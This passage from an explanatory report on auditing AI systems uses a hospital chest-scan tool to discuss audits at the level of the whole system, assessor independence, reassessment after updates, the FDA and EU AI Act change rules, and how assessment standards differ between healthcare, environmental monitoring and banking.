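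CONSORT-AI may need new items for generative AI. Ko and colleagues point out that it does not cover system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), the settings used to generate answers, or how users access the model. If the chest tool also used a language model to draft reports, changing any of these could alter the drafts, even if the version number stayed the same.

### "System" audits that measure the model

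Acceptance should test the whole system, but many audits do not. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) narrowed 4,259 search results to 58 documents on AI audits that consider system integration, or how well the parts of a system work together and with their surroundings. Even in this selected group, many documents treated measures of the model as measures of the system. One claimed to audit melanoma classification systems but measured only the models, using statistics such as sensitivity (the share of real cases that a model detects).

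The difference can be large. Suppose the chest model flags 90% of cancers, 95% of its flags reach the reading list, and radiologists open 80% of those scans the same day. If these steps are independent, only 68% of cancers get the same-day reading the hospital wanted (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80). An audit of the model would report 90%, and even a model that flagged every cancer would raise the 68% only to 76%.

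Technical performance was among the qualities assessed in 69% of the documents. Far fewer covered the three qualities that Davis and colleagues consider specific to integration:

- Compatibility, in 10.3%: whether the connections between parts work, for instance whether the archive sends scans in a format that the tool can read.
- Completeness, in 8.6%: whether a process has all the parts it needs, or whether an audit covers the full range of conditions in which people use the system.
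- Oversight, in 6.9%: whether it is clear who may make or overrule a decision, and whether they do so in practice.

Davis and colleagues compare AI auditing with aviation, where independent outsiders audit aircraft against a set standard and use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. Fewer than 5% of the AI documents referred to an established standard or certification, more than half did not specify an auditor's role, and 46.6% involved developers. Most auditors were neither external nor independent, so "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee".

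Part of the reason is limited access to the evidence, which is split among the hospital, the maker of the chest tool and the supplier of the image archive. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors. In one audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring all its suppliers to cooperate with an acceptance test before it signs the contracts.

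In their review, Davis and colleagues do not count how many audits confused the model with the system. They searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents they reviewed proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Practice inside companies could therefore be better or worse than these figures suggest.

### When the assessor helped with the design

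An assessor who joins during design can learn things that are hard to reconstruct later, such as which alternatives the team rejected and why. Early advice is also easier to follow. The owner of the skin-lesion tool, which a Z-Inspection panel helped to design, could still refine the tool's main goal after the panel's experts disagreed, which would have been much harder once the tool was finished.

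The difficulty comes at acceptance, when the assessor may have to judge their own advice. Suppose the assessor had advised the hospital to reorder the reading list, and the unflagged cancers now wait too long. Reporting this would mean admitting that the advice was partly wrong. Even an honest assessor might not look closely for a problem they believe they have already solved. They may also have become friends with the developers after a year of meetings.

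The clearest solution is to use two teams. The first advises during design and records its advice, its reasons and any disagreements, and the second assesses the finished system. Z-Inspection panels already keep a log, and Vetter and colleagues intend each round's record of what is known and unknown to serve as a baseline for later evaluations. The second team should probably list the issues it sees before reading the first team's advice, so that it doesn't only check whether the owner followed that advice. Using two teams costs more, and the second will need time to understand the system.

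A cheaper arrangement is to let one team do both jobs but limit what it may say during design. It could ask questions and write test cases, such as one requiring the tool to flag at least 90% of cancers in every age group, but the developer would decide how to meet them. The team would then have less of its own design to defend, although it might still defend a badly chosen criterion. Someone else, such as the hospital's safety committee, should therefore approve the criteria.

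If the hospital can afford only one team and wants its full advice, an outside reviewer could check the findings that depend on that advice. The report should list the team's recommendations and show which ones the developer adopted, so that readers know where the team was judging its own work. This arrangement may be enough for a tool that sorts appointment letters. For the chest tool, the cost of a second team seems justified because a missed problem could delay a cancer diagnosis.

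## Assessment after release: changes, reassessment and retirement

Suppose the hospital accepts the chest tool. A year later, the assessment report describes the version that the assessors tested, with the patients and staff of that time. The hospital needs to know whether the findings still hold for the tool as it is used now.

### Why a sound finding expires

Vetter and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee that a trustworthy system will stay trustworthy for its whole life. The changes they list would affect the chest tool in five ways:

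- The model: the supplier retrains it on new scans.
- The data: the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to receive patients from another district.
- The use: radiologists begin to treat an unflagged scan as probably healthy, although the hospital bought the tool only to sort the reading list.
- The surrounding software: an update to the image archive changes how scans reach the tool.
- Expert knowledge: specialists revise their view of which small shadows are suspicious.

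A change to the reference answers can overturn the original finding even if the tool has not changed. Suppose the assessors tested the tool on 1,000 scans and counted 50 errors, and specialists later reverse the reference answers for ten of the scans. Each reversal adds or removes one error, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 40 to 60. If the assessors kept the tool's answers, they can recount the errors without running the tool again.

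Staufer and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its "obsolescence criteria", meaning the changes after which readers should no longer rely on it. Their examples are substantial further training of the model, new system components and a different setting. The report should also state whether and when the auditors will repeat the evaluation. Auditors can only write obsolescence criteria if they know what their findings assume, and eight of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored stated no assumptions.

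### The same system or a changed one?

Repeating an assessment of an unchanged tool shows how consistent the assessment is. When a new version is assessed, a different result could reflect a change in the tool, inconsistency in the assessment, or both.

If a second team assesses the new version, it can separate the effects of the update from differences in the assessment by also assessing the old version. Any difference between the two teams' results for the old version comes from the assessment, and any difference between the second team's results for the two versions comes mostly from the update. This requires a working copy of the old version, which may be impossible to get if the supplier runs the model online and has switched that version off.

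Changes in the patients can also hide changes in the tool. Suppose the old version was right on 95% of last year's scans but only 91% of this year's, and the new version is right on 95% of this year's. The scans became harder for the tool and the update made up for it, but someone who compared only the two 95% figures would miss both changes. Assessors therefore need a fixed set of cases to isolate the effect of the update and a fresh set to measure how the tool performs on current patients.

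### Equal accuracy, different errors

Even a frozen set can mislead if assessors report only the total. Suppose the old and new versions each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 scans, so both are 95% accurate. If they share only 20 of those errors, the new version has corrected 30 old errors and made 30 new ones on scans that the old version got right.

The errors might divide by age like this:

| | Under 50 (200 patients) | 50 and over (800 patients) | All (1,000 patients) |
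|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both versions | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Old errors that the new version corrects | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| New errors | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Old version's error rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New version's error rate | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |

An assessor would have been right to record that the old version was equally accurate for both age groups. In the new version, errors are six times as common among younger patients. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two systems on the same cases, would show no difference if applied to the whole set, because the new version corrects 30 errors and introduces 30 others.

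The kind of error matters as much as who it affects. If the update eliminated some false alarms but missed as many additional cancers, it would leave more patients with cancer waiting, again with no change in accuracy.

Some new errors may be due to chance if the tool's answers vary from run to run. The assessors can check by running the old version several times. If each rerun produces about five errors that the previous run did not, 30 new errors in the updated version suggest a real change, but if each produces about 25, most of the 30 are probably noise. A report on an update should give the numbers of new and corrected errors for each important group, as well as overall accuracy. A radiologist could also review all 30 new errors to see whether they have something in common.

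### When to reassess

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of an audit to how quickly the thing under examination changes. They wrote for the leading AI developers, but the same division works for a hospital:

| Timing | Suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic deep review, once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security and how an organisation responds to incidents | Anything that goes wrong soon after a review |
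| Review after an event | New releases, further training and serious incidents | Gradual changes that nobody recognises as an event |
| Continuous automated monitoring | Settings, outputs, drift in the data and patterns of use | Anything that nobody chose to log, and questions of value |

A periodic review can include interviews and observation, so reviewers could discover that radiologists have started to ignore unflagged scans. But periodic review is slow. Suppose the chest tool's detection rate falls from 90% to 80% at a random point in the year. An annual review would detect this six months later on average. If two patients with cancer are scanned each day, the drop would have left about 36 more of them unflagged by then.

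A review after an event is faster if somebody reports the event. The supplier may announce a new version, but the hospital's patients can change gradually, with no specific date to report.

How quickly continuous monitoring detects a problem depends on what it measures. The hospital can count flags without waiting for diagnoses. At 200 scans a day, a tool that flags 10% of scans will produce about 140 flags a week. If it starts to flag 15%, the weekly count will rise to about 210, far outside the normal variation (a standard deviation of about 11). But the count could stay at 140 while the tool flags the wrong patients, as might happen after the update in the example.

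Detection rates are more informative but take longer to measure. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital would need about 70 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%. That would take five weeks, plus the time to confirm the diagnoses. If only one cancer in ten is in a patient under 50, noticing the same fall in that group would take nearly a year.

It therefore makes sense to use monitoring mainly to decide when people should look more closely. The system owner usually runs the monitoring, so an independent assessor should check that it works, for instance by feeding in scans with a known fault to see whether an alert appears.

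Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that repeating a full evaluation after every change can be too expensive. They want standards to specify what owners can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes require a formal reassessment. They give no figures on how often released systems drift far enough to fail a criterion, so their paper is not enough to decide how often to run the periodic tests.

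### Ethical maintenance in Z-Inspection

The resolve phase can include monitoring, which Vetter and colleagues call "ethical maintenance". One early benefit is up-to-date documentation of the system's present and past states, which helps the people who maintain the system and those who later replace it.

This is a sensible aim, but Vetter and colleagues set no schedule or triggers for it, and they do not report any findings from ethical maintenance in their five cases. They also consider Z-Inspection less suitable than other methods for continuous auditing, in which software checks a system in nearly real time. A panel of 10 to 20 unpaid experts would struggle to meet after every update. The owner could do the routine monitoring and recall a few relevant panel members when something important changes. Those members would need the original panel's log to know which of its conclusions the change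 affects.

### Certificates that lapse

A certificate with a fixed expiry date is simple, but the system may change soon after it is assessed. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate remains valid only while its assumptions hold. The certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and define which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review is complete. Companies would also warn their auditors of planned changes.

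Organisations with a security certificate already have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation firms must seek an amendment to their approval if changes mean they no longer meet its requirements. But AI systems may change far more often than aircraft operators do, and the effects can be subtle or gradual.

A certificate also can't lapse unless somebody notices that an assumption has failed. Outsiders can check a version number fairly easily if the supplier changes it with every update, but they can't easily check whether radiologists still read every scan. The company usually knows about a change first, and has a reason to call it minor if it would otherwise lose its certificate. For conditions that only the company can observe, the certificate should therefore require regular evidence that they still hold.

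The main unsettled question is which changes are material, meaning important enough to require reassessment. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus for AI, even on how large a change in capability should count. A threshold based on accuracy alone would miss the update in the example, which left accuracy at 95%. A threshold applied to each update separately could also miss a gradual decline. If updates that lower accuracy by less than one point count as minor, ten updates that each lower it by half a point would reduce it by five points without triggering a review.

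Bisconti and Galisai suggest a better starting point, which is whether a change affects the system's intended purpose, its risks or the range of performance the evidence supports. They also want the provider to write down the decision rule in advance. For the chest tool, the rule could require reassessment whenever a new version adds more than a set number of missed cancers in any age group. Someone would still have to choose the number, but at least they would do so before knowing which updates it would block.

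### The American route: approve the plan in advance

US law lets a medical device manufacturer settle some of these questions before release. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no further application. This applies to all kinds of device, as FDA explained in a January 2025 webinar.

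FDA published its advice for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and replaced it with a new edition under the same title in August 2025. According to FDA's summary, the new edition still recommends a three-part plan covering the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk add in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the new edition sets out when a change still requires a new application. Neither edition is legally binding in itself.

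In the 2024 edition, the process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining the model on new scans or making it work with another scanner. The changes should improve or maintain safety or effectiveness, and must keep the device within its intended use.
2. For each change, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and tell users. It sets the pass conditions in advance.
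3. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the two sides can't resolve problems with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and FDA may still authorise the device.
4. When the manufacturer makes a planned change, it tests the new version on data that it has kept separate from development. It compares the result with both the original version and the most recent one.
5. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, records the evidence and updates the information for users. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
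6. If a change is not in the plan, the manufacturer follows the usual rules for changes to a device. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, it will probably need a new application.

The comparison with the original version in step 4 would reveal the gradual decline that a threshold for each update could miss. The plan's pass conditions determine whether it would stop the update in the example. The update would pass if the plan required only 95% accuracy overall, but fail if the plan required an error rate below 8% in each age group. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider which high-risk groups to evaluate and how to prevent improvements in one area from making another unacceptably worse.

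FDA checks the plan before the change, but the manufacturer tests the change and keeps the evidence. When the manufacturer next applies for authorisation, it has to summarise its changes, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. If a manufacturer breaks its plan, FDA can take legal action, including seizing the devices. This gives manufacturers a good reason to follow the plan, but it is not an independent assessment of each new version.

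Plans can also allow a device to change differently at different hospitals. The same product could then behave differently at two hospitals, so an assessor's finding at one might not hold at the other. A hospital should ask whether its copy adapts to local data. FDA recommends that user information describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the device's current performance, which would help an outside assessor decide what to retest.

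### The European route: reassess substantial modifications

The EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in many sectors, also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. The text adopted in 2024 defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose.

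1. Before release, the provider completes a conformity assessment and describes any planned changes in the technical documentation.
2. After release, the provider follows a post-market monitoring plan. It collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, partly from the organisations that use it, and reports serious incidents to the authorities.
3. When the system changes, the provider decides whether the change is a substantial modification.
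4. If it is, the system needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, the changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties. Before retraining the chest tool on its own scans, a hospital should therefore find out whether this would count as a substantial modification. It would also have to consider the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

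Who verifies the evidence depends on the product. For a medical device that already needs outside assessment, a notified body (an assessment organisation designated by a government) also checks the AI requirements. For most other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The provider of a hiring tool could therefore classify its own update as minor, or classify it as substantial and reassess the tool, without any outsider examining the evidence. Authorities can demand the documents afterwards, but they need to know there is something to check.

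| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Medical devices with an authorised plan | High-risk AI systems in many sectors |
| Who reviews planned changes in advance | FDA | A notified body for some systems and the provider for others |
| Who tests a planned change | The manufacturer | The provider |
| What an unplanned change requires | The usual device rules, often with a new application | A new conformity assessment if the change is substantial |
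| Who monitors the system in use | The manufacturer | The provider, with data from users |

The American plan is more specific, since the FDA sees the pass conditions for each change before anyone makes it. The European definition can cover changes nobody anticipated, but two providers could easily disagree about whether an update "affects" compliance. Under both, the company releasing an update normally produces the evidence that it is safe. A hospital that wants independent evidence would have to arrange it, for example by repeating its silent run before each major update and giving the results to an outside assessor.

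Generative AI makes both approaches harder to apply, because a device may depend on a general-purpose model that another company updates. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on topics including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

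### Retirement and replacement

Withdrawing a system can itself cause harm. Vetter and colleagues point out that other systems may depend on it. If the reading-list software treats a missing flag as "not suspicious", switching off the chest tool would send every scan to the ordinary queue without an error message. An assessor can test for this in a copy of the hospital's systems before the final switch-off.

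The hospital and the supplier should also agree on which records to keep. An investigator explaining a missed cancer will need to know which version examined the scan, what it received and produced, and what the radiologist did next. Bisconti and Galisai recommend keeping a history of changes and tamper-evident logs of inputs, outputs and the model version. To compare the old tool with its replacement, assessors will also need the frozen cases, their reference answers, the old version's individual outputs and, if possible, a working copy of it.

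The legal minimum for keeping logs may be too short. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after release, but automatic logs for a minimum of only six months unless other laws require more. A patient whose cancer the tool missed might not learn of it until a year later. US rules in 2024 required device manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release for sale. A manufacturer's records won't necessarily show what happened in a particular hospital, so the hospital should set its own retention period, within the limits of privacy law.

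Vetter and colleagues suggest that the logs from a Z-Inspection assessment can help develop the next system. Assessors of the new system could reuse the list of risks, the criteria, the scenarios and the record of disagreements. They could also reuse the test cases if the new developer has not trained on them. They should not reuse the old system's error rates or the finding on its fairness, because the new system may make different errors even if it is just as accurate.

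Some of the old tool's mistakes can pass to its successor through the data. If radiologists looked less carefully at scans that the old tool had not flagged, they will have missed some of the same cancers and reported those scans as healthy. A successor trained on those reports could learn to miss similar cancers, and a test that used the same reports as reference answers would count the misses as correct. At least some of the reference answers should therefore come from later diagnoses, or from radiologists who never saw the old tool's flags.

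A manufacturer can bring a device to the US market through the 510(k) route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, FDA requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this rule, a new device could be cleared by matching an updated version that only the existing device's manufacturer had tested.

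## How standards differ between sectors

Healthcare, environmental monitoring and bank lending differ on almost everything an assessor needs to know before starting. Assessors of the chest tool could rely on medicine's reporting guidelines, regulators and ways of confirming a diagnosis. In another sector, they might find no equivalent, or one with a different purpose.

### Three sectors compared

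The table covers one kind of system from each sector: the Copenhagen tool that recognises cardiac arrest in emergency calls, a system that monitors heather fields using satellite images, and a US bank's model for deciding who gets a loan.

| | Cardiac arrest tool | Heather map | US credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be harmed | The patient, and others who need an ambulance | Habitats and wildlife, and landowners if officials act on the map | The bank, its borrowers and the people it refuses |
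| The true answer | What ambulance crews and hospitals find | What ecologists find on the ground | Whether the borrower repays |
| Cost of a missed case | Someone may die within minutes | Damage continues until the next image or survey | The bank loses money on a bad loan |
| Cost of a false alarm | An ambulance may go to the wrong patient | An ecologist wastes a visit | A reliable applicant gets no loan |
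| Measurement standards | Medical device standards and reporting guidelines | General standards for geographic data, such as ISO 19157, which sets no minimum quality | Supervisors' guidance, with thresholds that each bank chooses |
| Legal route | Medical device law and, in the EU, the AI Act | Usually no approval specific to AI | Usually no approval of the model, but supervision of the bank |
| Who may assess | In the EU, a notified body for most diagnostic software | Anyone the owner chooses | The bank's own staff or outside experts |

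A model's predictions are hardest to check in banking. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An assessor who tests the model only on past borrowers can't measure how often it refuses reliable applicants.

**US bank models.** In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

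The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Its examples are financial losses, errors in financial statements and flawed financial decisions. Wrongly refusing someone a loan is not among them, although other US laws prohibit discrimination in lending. An assessor who used this definition in a hospital would look for losses to the hospital and could overlook harm to patients.

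The guidance also uses a weaker idea of independence. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get changes made. Those experts can work for the bank, so they may have a stake in the result. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, though KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on both.

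**Medical devices in the EU.** The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment under a law listed in Annex I. A system is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or scoring the creditworthiness of individuals. The cardiac arrest tool could qualify both ways, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device and Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider of a system that qualifies both ways follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, which also covers the AI Act's requirements.

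The amendments moved machinery out of this double system, so its AI requirements will come under machinery law. Medical devices stayed under both laws, which DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, called a missed opportunity. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them too, as part of a separate revision of the device rules. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. The evidence a device maker needs may therefore change again.

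Annex III of the EU AI Act has no general entry for environmental monitoring, so an AI system that maps heather would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. Classification depends more on a system's use than on its subject. A safety component in the public water supply is on the list, even if it analyses much the same kind of data as a system that monitors a lake for research. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classification.

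The law also determines which assessors are available. Under the July amendments, notified bodies apply for codes that describe the products and technologies they are competent to assess. A body assessing the cardiac arrest tool would need the medical device code and probably the audio and text codes. The heather map matches the image code, but no product code covers environmental monitoring. A body that specialises in medical images could offer to assess the map, but its codes would not show any knowledge of heathland.

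### One requirement, two systems: accuracy

Overall accuracy is almost useless for assessing the cardiac arrest tool. Only about 0.8% of the calls in the Copenhagen recordings were cardiac arrests, so a tool that never raised an alert would have been right 99.2% of the time. Assessors need at least the tool's sensitivity (the share of arrests it recognises) and the share of its alerts that are correct.

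Both definitions work for the heather map if "arrest" becomes "heather in poor condition". The pass mark is harder to transfer. Suppose both systems detect 85% of real cases and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. If 10% of the heather is in poor condition, 76% of the map's alerts will be correct, but with cardiac arrests as rare as they were in Copenhagen, only 19% of the tool's alerts will be. Under a rule that half of all alerts must be correct, the map would pass and the tool would fail, although they are equally good at telling real cases from the rest.

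Sectors also differ in whether errors can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 hectares are in poor condition, and a map misses 200 of them but wrongly flags 200 healthy hectares. Its estimate of the total is still right, which may be all a ministry needs for a national report. A warden who uses the same map to decide where to work would waste a fifth of the effort. In emergency calls, a false alarm about one patient does not make up for missing another patient's cardiac arrest.

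The basic test design carries over, with one important change. Assessors can treat most emergency calls as separate cases, but neighbouring plots of heather share the same soil, weather and often the same satellite image. Suppose ecologists check 50 plots at each of 20 sites, and results within a site have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect":

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

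The 1,000 plots then give about as much information as 93 independent ones. For a map that is 90% accurate, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all the plots were treated as independent. An assessor who copied the hospital's method would report far too small a margin of error.

The reference data have to be new. For the calls, assessors can use what the ambulance crew or hospital found. For the heather, ecologists have to visit the plots soon after the satellite takes its image. They may disagree about what counts as poor condition, so several of them should judge some of the same plots separately.

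Someone also has to decide how cautious each system should be. If a system gives reliable probabilities, it should raise an alert when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. That happens when:

probability of a real case > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a cardiac arrest is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should raise an alert at any probability above 1%. If missing a damaged field is only three times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold is 25%. The formula is the same in both sectors, but how bad each error is remains partly a value judgement. It may also change with the number of alerts, if dispatchers tire of false ones.

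| Part of the assessment | Cardiac arrest tool | Heather map | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Sensitivity, and the share of alerts that are correct | The same | Yes |
| Test design | New cases, random sampling and margins of error | The same, with an allowance for neighbouring plots | Mostly |
| Documentation | Version, data sources, settings and individual errors | The same | Yes |
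| Reference data | Ambulance and hospital records | Field surveys | No |
| Thresholds | Depend on the harm from a missed arrest and the ambulances available | Depend on the harm to the habitat and the budget for visits | No |
| Affected groups | Callers with different languages and accents | Different regions, types of heath and landowners | No |
| Legal evidence | Files for device law and the AI Act | Whatever the agency's contract or other laws require | No |

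### A general process for every sector

Vetter and colleagues are "convinced" that other sectors can easily use Z-Inspection. They mainly argue that the process does not depend on a particular set of values. A panel could map its issues to the principles of UNESCO or the OECD instead of the EU's seven requirements, without changing the other steps. The panel can also skip questions that don't apply. ALTAI, for example, has many questions about cyberattacks, which Vetter and colleagues found irrelevant for devices with no internet connection.

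The case for using the same procedure across sectors is persuasive, because a panel can check conflicts of interest, set boundaries and ask the owner for evidence whether the system is used in cardiology or ecology. But the process leaves the panel to decide on reference data and thresholds, which have to be set afresh for each sector. A panel without an expert in spatial data could follow every step and still treat 1,000 neighbouring plots as independent.

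The evidence is also weighted toward healthcare, which supplied four of the five cases. Vetter and colleagues sensibly kept only refinements that had proved useful in at least one other assessment, but with this mix of cases, a refinement could pass without anyone having tried it outside medicine. The heather case shows that a panel can apply the process in another sector, but a single case can't show that the findings are as reliable there as in healthcare.

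### Separate standards for each domain

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that standards for robustness need to be domain-specific. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metrics or thresholds. They say "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

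Two studies of similar neural networks that look for disease in medical images tested robustness in different ways. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States to see whether it still worked on a different population. A tool could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so a hospital would learn very little from a certificate that only described the tool as "robust".

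The comparison supports the claim that context matters, but it doesn't show that standards should be divided by sector. Both systems belong to healthcare, so a single healthcare standard could also be too general. The researchers may not have tested everything each tool needed, either. A kidney cancer detector can also be used on patients unlike those in its training data, and its researchers did train and test it on images from different sources. Part of the method did carry over, since both studies used the same main measure, the area under the curve before and after the disturbance.

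Tamponi and colleagues want horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, to set common terms and principles. Domain standards would build on these by listing the likely disturbances in each sector, and an online repository would collect current tests and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods to keep the repository up to date, but someone independent would need to review the proposals because a provider might propose a test that its own product passes easily.

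### Horizontal standards with sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar solution but emphasize the common part more. A horizontal standard would define the types of test, the process and the format of the evidence. A sector profile would add one sector's metrics, thresholds and operating conditions. For example, a clinical triage profile could require a minimum sensitivity for a stated range of disease rates, and reliable probabilities in each demographic group. A rail profile could use the same basic tests with different thresholds.

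This fits the accuracy example best. The horizontal standard would cover the definitions and documentation, and the profile would cover the field surveys and how serious a missed case is. Laboratories could reuse their tools and experience without treating a missed arrest and a missed patch of heather as equally serious.

However, a profile would sometimes have to change the test as well as the threshold, as the clustered plots show. One profile per sector may also be too few, because even two medical imaging tools can differ a lot. Bisconti and Galisai allow for profiles for particular applications, but each one needs experts to write and maintain it. Medicine has regulators and companies with a strong interest in doing that work. Heather monitoring may never get a profile, because few people need one and the high-risk rules don't require it.

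A profile also doesn't have to contain numbers. The Federal Reserve leaves performance thresholds to each bank, partly because similar models can pose different risks at different banks. A pass at one bank therefore can't be compared with a pass at another unless both publish their thresholds.

Bisconti and Galisai warn that with two layers, a sector regulator and a digital regulator may each assume that the other is checking something, leaving a gap. They recommend training assessors in both layers. They argue for their approach but present no trial of it, so it remains unproven that laboratories using such profiles would agree more often. Still, of the three positions, theirs explains most clearly what to reuse and what to replace.

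The EU's July amendments require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. Such standards could serve as sector profiles for medical devices, but probably not for environmental monitoring, because no product law on the Act's list covers it.

### The EU's standards and deadlines

Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

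The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so an assessor could use it to check whether the maker of the cardiac arrest tool has a procedure for testing accuracy, but not to decide whether 85% sensitivity is enough.

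Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development, including the draft trustworthiness framework. The standards supporting the Act were originally due by April 2025, and the count of 18 is a poor measure of progress on them because it includes technical reports and standards on other subjects.

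The lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthiness affects companies as well as assessors. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK, and 11 raised this problem. The researchers drew the sample from their own contacts and it leaned towards software companies, so it can't show how common the problem is in hospitals or banks.

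The European Union gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies already working under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
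| 2 August 2028 | The rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply |

A system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless it is for public authorities. The cardiac arrest tool has been in routine use at a public emergency service since 2020, so it may have until August 2030 to comply if its design does not change significantly. A new version released in 2028 could have to comply much sooner. An assessor should check a system's release date and change history before deciding which legal requirements to apply.

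The delay gives assessors more time to prepare but leaves them without common criteria for longer. Two assessors who examine the same tool in early 2027 may choose different accuracy tests without either breaking a harmonised standard. Assessors can reduce this inconsistency by publishing their tests and thresholds and recording which edition of any draft standard they used.

Even a finished standard may change quickly. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows some AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The committee addresses the remaining comments in a second edition, which it starts work on immediately after the first is published. A company that passes under the first edition might need further evidence under the second.

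Missing standards could also increase the demand for outside assessors. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the July amendments, the maker of a high-risk AI product can do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. If the standards on accuracy or human oversight are still missing in August 2028 and no substitute exists, these manufacturers will need a notified body.

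There may not be enough notified bodies ready by then. Bodies already designated under product law can assess AI requirements under that designation, if authorities have checked certain competences. But under the amendments this arrangement lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules apply to medical devices. A device maker planning an assessment for summer 2028 should check that its chosen body has applied for the new designation and has the right codes for both the product and the technology.

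## What happened when frameworks were used in new sectors

Assessors have already taken several frameworks into new sectors. A framework transfers successfully if it passes four tests:

- Completion: assessors can finish the process with the people, evidence and time available in the new sector.
- Relevance: they find the problems that matter there.
- Agreement: different teams reach the same findings about the same system.
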